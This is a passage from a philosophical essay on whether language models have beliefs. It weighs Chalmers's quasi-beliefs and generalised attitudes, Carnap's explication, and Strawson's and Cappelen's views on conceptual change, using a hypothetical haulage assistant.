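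A meaningless label doesn't show that there is no belief, just as a list of numbered brain cells wouldn't show that Ruth had decided nothing about the job in Leeds. McDermott's test only puts the burden of proof on whoever chose the familiar name. Smolin and Wilder's work on language models shows how to begin meeting that burden. They inferred a number from a model's answers and called it z, but it would have predicted the model's choices equally well under any other name.

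The test is also harder to apply to a language model than to the programs of 1976. Engineers don't label the parts of the network with English words, so there is usually nothing to rename. The familiar words appear in the model's output instead. A customer who reads "I believe the bridge is closed" will draw conclusions from the verb, and a programmer can't replace it with G0041 without making the message useless to her.

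### Chalmers on attitudes without minds

The philosopher David Chalmers has made two proposals for keeping the useful part of mental vocabulary. The first is in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, where he argues that we can't understand an AI system just by finding which concepts are active in it. Suppose a bank's system represents that the bank often refuses loans to members of some group. If this is a belief, the system has an accurate picture of what the bank does. If it is a goal, the system may be trying to make the bank refuse them. The belief and the goal involve the same proposition, so we need to know which attitude the system has towards it.

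He would like researchers to build a "thought logger", which would keep a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with probability 0.8 that moving the queen to a certain square will win, then the goal of making that move.

Chalmers grants that "belief" and "desire" have many connotations from the human case, so he introduces generalised propositional attitudes, which include the models, goals and probabilities that engineers already talk about. Their contents need not resemble sentences. A mouse's internal map of its surroundings counts, because it can be accurate or inaccurate. The system need not have a mind either. A thermostat, for example, represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. Chalmers avoids the dispute between McCarthy and Searle because nobody has to call the thermostat's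 state a belief.

Such an attitude requires at least a state with a content and some role in what the system does. Chalmers admits that defining the exact conditions would take work. He discusses two ideas about how a state gets its content. One is that the state carries information about something, as a brain cell does if it fires when an edge is in view. The other is that the system uses the state to guide what it does about something. He also expects AI systems to obey some version of the principle that whoever wants a result will do what they believe will bring it about, which he thinks is plausibly part of what it is to believe and desire. So he keeps one conceptual connection, between belief and action, and leaves open whether the system is conscious, has a mind, or reasons as people do. His account of these attitudes does not cover whether the system is answerable to anyone.

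Chalmers thinks there may be several notions close to the ordinary notion of belief, and he calls them belief1, belief2 and so on. He thinks arguments about which of them is really belief are at least partly about words, but that we can still ask which systems have each one. A defender of the objection could accept all this, because if there are several notions, the dispatcher has to tell the customer which one he means.

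Chalmers's later proposal, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, starts from a system's behaviour. He describes the systems people talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief that the bridge is closed if we can interpret it as believing this, based on its behaviour and an appropriate scheme of interpretation. Philosophers who follow Davidson or Dennett may say that this is what belief is. Chalmers uses it only to define "quasi-belief", so his definition can't be wrong about belief.

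The difference between belief and quasi-belief matters because being interpretable as having a belief may not be enough to have it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes a pure view, on which it is enough, from a supplemented view, on which some further background conditions must also hold. Some versions of the pure view might imply that thermometers have beliefs, which would be awkward for a theory of belief but would only show that the standard for quasi-belief is low. Chalmers, in a passage quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), calls quasi-beliefs "cheap" and says that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has some about the shape of the flat.

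A system can have many quasi-beliefs but few generalised attitudes. If the replies in Sloman's enormous table were good enough, the program that used it would have as many quasi-beliefs as a person, because we could interpret it as believing all sorts of things. But it might have hardly any generalised attitudes, because no state inside it would keep track of the bridge and guide both its answers and its routes.

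Chalmers's definition leaves open whether a quasi-belief is also a real belief. We can interpret Ana's behaviour in the same way, so she has quasi-beliefs too, and hers are real beliefs. In ordinary English, though, "quasi" suggests something that falls short of the real thing. Someone who says that the assistant "only quasi-believes" that the bridge is closed is denying that it really believes this. Chalmers's definition doesn't imply that denial, so it needs a separate argument.

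Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, accept that quasi-beliefs help us predict and explain what a system does, but they point out that behaviour alone can't show which quasi-beliefs are real beliefs. They add that a language model learnt to talk about its states by imitating people, whereas we don't suppose that an animal learnt its pain behaviour by imitation. They therefore think that anyone who suspects that having a mind takes more than behaviour should look inside the system. This is a sensible use of the concept, because it lets researchers agree on what they are trying to explain before they agree on what to call it.

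Congdon thinks that quasi-belief applies too easily to be of much help. ELIZA, the program that imitated a therapist, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its clients, yet talking to a language model seems different in kind from talking to ELIZA. He also objects that if a user asks a model to act as a villain, its quasi-beliefs "invert instantly", and a state that one prompt can reverse hardly seems psychological at all. He suggests it may be more useful to say that these systems predict and steer.

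Whether the villain's quasi-beliefs invert depends on what else changes. Suppose the haulage assistant, playing a villain, tells the customer that the bridge is open but still sends the lorries the long way round. Under an appropriate scheme, we would interpret its message as part of the act, as we do with an actor, and ascribe to the assistant the same quasi-belief as before. If it starts sending the lorries to the closed bridge, its quasi-belief has changed. Congdon's alternative words don't avoid the difficulty either. Saying that the assistant predicts that the bridge will be closed tomorrow already ascribes to it an attitude towards a proposition, and we can ask what follows from that too.

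### Carnap's fish and Strawson's complaint

Chalmers calls his project conceptual engineering, a recent name for deliberately improving our concepts. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether this changes the subject. Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher of science, described the method in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) and called it explication, which means replacing an everyday concept with a more exact one that serves a given purpose.

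Carnap's example of an explication was "fish". In its older everyday use, the word covered almost any animal that lives in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower one, which Carnap called Piscis and which covers cold-blooded animals with backbones that have gills throughout their lives. They did this because the animals in the new class have far more in common, which allows many more general truths to be stated about them, and not because they had found the old definition to be false. Carnap required the new concept to be similar enough to the old one to be used in most of the same cases, to have exact rules, to be fruitful in this way, and to be as simple as the other requirements allow. He thought an explication could be more or less satisfactory, but not right or wrong.

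Smolin and Wilder's z would make a fairly good explication of belief. It is exact, because a formula connects it with every choice the model makes. It is fruitful, because it lets researchers predict choices in one domain from what they learnt in another. And it is similar to people's degrees of belief, which decision theorists have long measured by asking how people would bet. It has no connection with sincerity or blame, but Carnap would ask whether anyone needs those to predict a model's choices.

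In 1963 the Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson made the best-known criticism of this method, in a volume of essays on Carnap. He argued that if someone is puzzled by a concept we use outside science, giving him rules for a scientific concept changes the subject instead of solving his problem. He compared this to giving a physiology textbook to a man who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

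Carnap answered in the same volume by comparing concepts to tools. Everyday language is like a pocketknife, useful for a hundred different jobs, but someone who needs a very thin slice of tissue for a microscope should use a microtome, a machine built for that purpose. The comparison is a good defence of creating specialised concepts, but it doesn't help someone who wanted to understand the everyday ones.

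In 1818, a New York jury had to decide whether a state law requiring the inspection of fish oil covered whale oil. A merchant named Samuel Judd had refused to pay the inspection fee for three barrels of it. A naturalist testified that whales are not fish, but the jury decided that Judd had to pay. The jurors could have known this zoology and still reached the same verdict, because they had to decide what the law covered, and the people who wrote it may well have used "fish" in the older sense, which included whales.

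Whether Strawson's charge holds therefore depends on what the questioner wants to know. An engineer who asks what the assistant believes about the bridge, because she wants to know where it will send the next lorry, can use the weak concept without changing the subject. But the customer who asks whether the system really believed the bridge was closed wants to know whether anyone had considered her delivery. Answering her in terms of z would change the subject, like the physiology textbook in Strawson's example.

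### A topic that outlasts a change of meaning

The philosopher Herman Cappelen replied to Strawson in *Fixing Language* (2018). He accepts that when we revise a concept, the word may come to apply to different things. But he denies that this must change the topic, because topics are coarser than meanings. Suppose a teacher at a weak school says Serena is clever, and so does a professor who compares her with his best students. They use different standards, so "clever" does not apply to exactly the same people in both statements. Yet Serena's grandmother can truthfully report that they both said the same thing about her. Cappelen gives no formula for how far a meaning can shift before the topic changes, and he thinks this may itself be disputed.

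He doesn't need this reply to defend machine belief, because Cappelen and Dever argue that systems like ChatGPT have beliefs in the ordinary sense. But someone who accepts a change of concept can use it. Suppose the haulage firm's manager is reviewing last year's delays. In March a human planner believed that the bridge was closed when it was open, and in June the new assistant did too. The manager writes that both delays had the same cause, a false belief about the bridge. Even if the assistant had a belief only in a weaker sense, it would be pedantic to tell her that she has changed the topic. She wanted to know why the lorries went the wrong way, and the false belief helps to explain that in both cases.

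This seems a good answer to Strawson, but it doesn't answer Bennett and Hacker. Two people can discuss the same topic even if an inference that is sound in one person's sense of a word fails in the other's. If the manager goes on to suggest that both planners should apologise, the weak concept doesn't support her conclusion. Even if Cappelen is right that the topic can stay the same, we still need the list of inferences that remain sound.

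### What the concept of belief is for

Other philosophers look to the purpose of a concept. Sally Haslanger, an American philosopher, argued in a 2000 paper on gender and race that we should ask what we want a concept to do, and not only what people currently mean by it. She thought a revised account could still be an account of the same thing if the word kept its central functions. In *The Revisionist's Rubric* (2018), Michael Prinzing used this idea to answer Strawson. He argued that we don't change the subject when we replace a concept with one that serves the same function, even if the new one applies to different things.

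Cappelen doubts that concepts have functions in any useful sense. He suggests, for example, that the concept of salmon has no function except to let us talk about salmon. That doubt is reasonable for salmon, but it is easier to say what we use the concept of belief for: predicting what people will do, deciding whether to trust what they tell us, and holding them to account.

The weaker concepts work well for prediction, since quasi-belief and weak belief are defined by it. If prediction is the main function of the concept of belief, Prinzing could say that the engineer who asks what the assistant believes is still talking about belief. Smolin and Wilder note that they have tested only single decisions, not longer tasks, so we don't yet know how far such predictions extend.

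Trusting someone's testimony requires more. When Ana says she believes the bridge is closed, we usually come to believe it ourselves, because we assume she is well placed to know. A system's weak beliefs may predict its behaviour perfectly without being a good guide to the world. Suppose the bridge is closed on 100 days out of 5,000. The assistant treats it as closed on 95 of those 100 days, but because of old notices it also does so on 49 of the 4,900 days when the bridge is open. If we know what the assistant weakly believes, we can predict exactly where it will send the lorries, but it is right on only 95 (66 per cent) of the 144 days when it weakly believes the bridge is closed.

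We can keep a record of how often the assistant is right, as we would for a barometer, and rely on it accordingly. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* supports this kind of reliance. It argues that a language model's words have no meaning, but accepts that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from them. But when Ana tells a friend that the bridge is closed, she also vouches for it. If she was careless and he loses half a day, he can complain to her, and she may be more careful next time. A weak belief together with a good record gives us a reason to rely on what the assistant tells us, but it doesn't mean that the assistant has vouched for it.

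The concept changes most when we want to hold someone to account. Courts often have to find out what a person believed. A driver who went round a barrier because he thought the bridge had reopened is less to blame than one who knew it was unsafe, and he may be even less to blame if a police officer had waved him on. Investigators can ask a similar question about the haulage assistant. The fault probably lies with its developers if it had the newer notice and still acted on the old one, and with the firm if nobody gave it the newer notice. So even a weak concept of belief can help us find out who is responsible, but it gives us no reason to blame the assistant itself.

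Haslanger and Prinzing's approach therefore doesn't give one answer for machine belief. The weak concept keeps the function of predicting, part of the function of trusting, and little of the function of holding to account. To say whether it keeps the topic, they would have to say which function is central. Dennett and Chalmers mostly write about predicting and explaining behaviour, so it is natural for them to think little is lost. But we also care what people believed when there is nothing left to predict. Historians still ask whether Neville Chamberlain believed Hitler's assurances at Munich in 1938, although he died in 1940. They want to understand what he did, and many also want to know how far to blame him for it.
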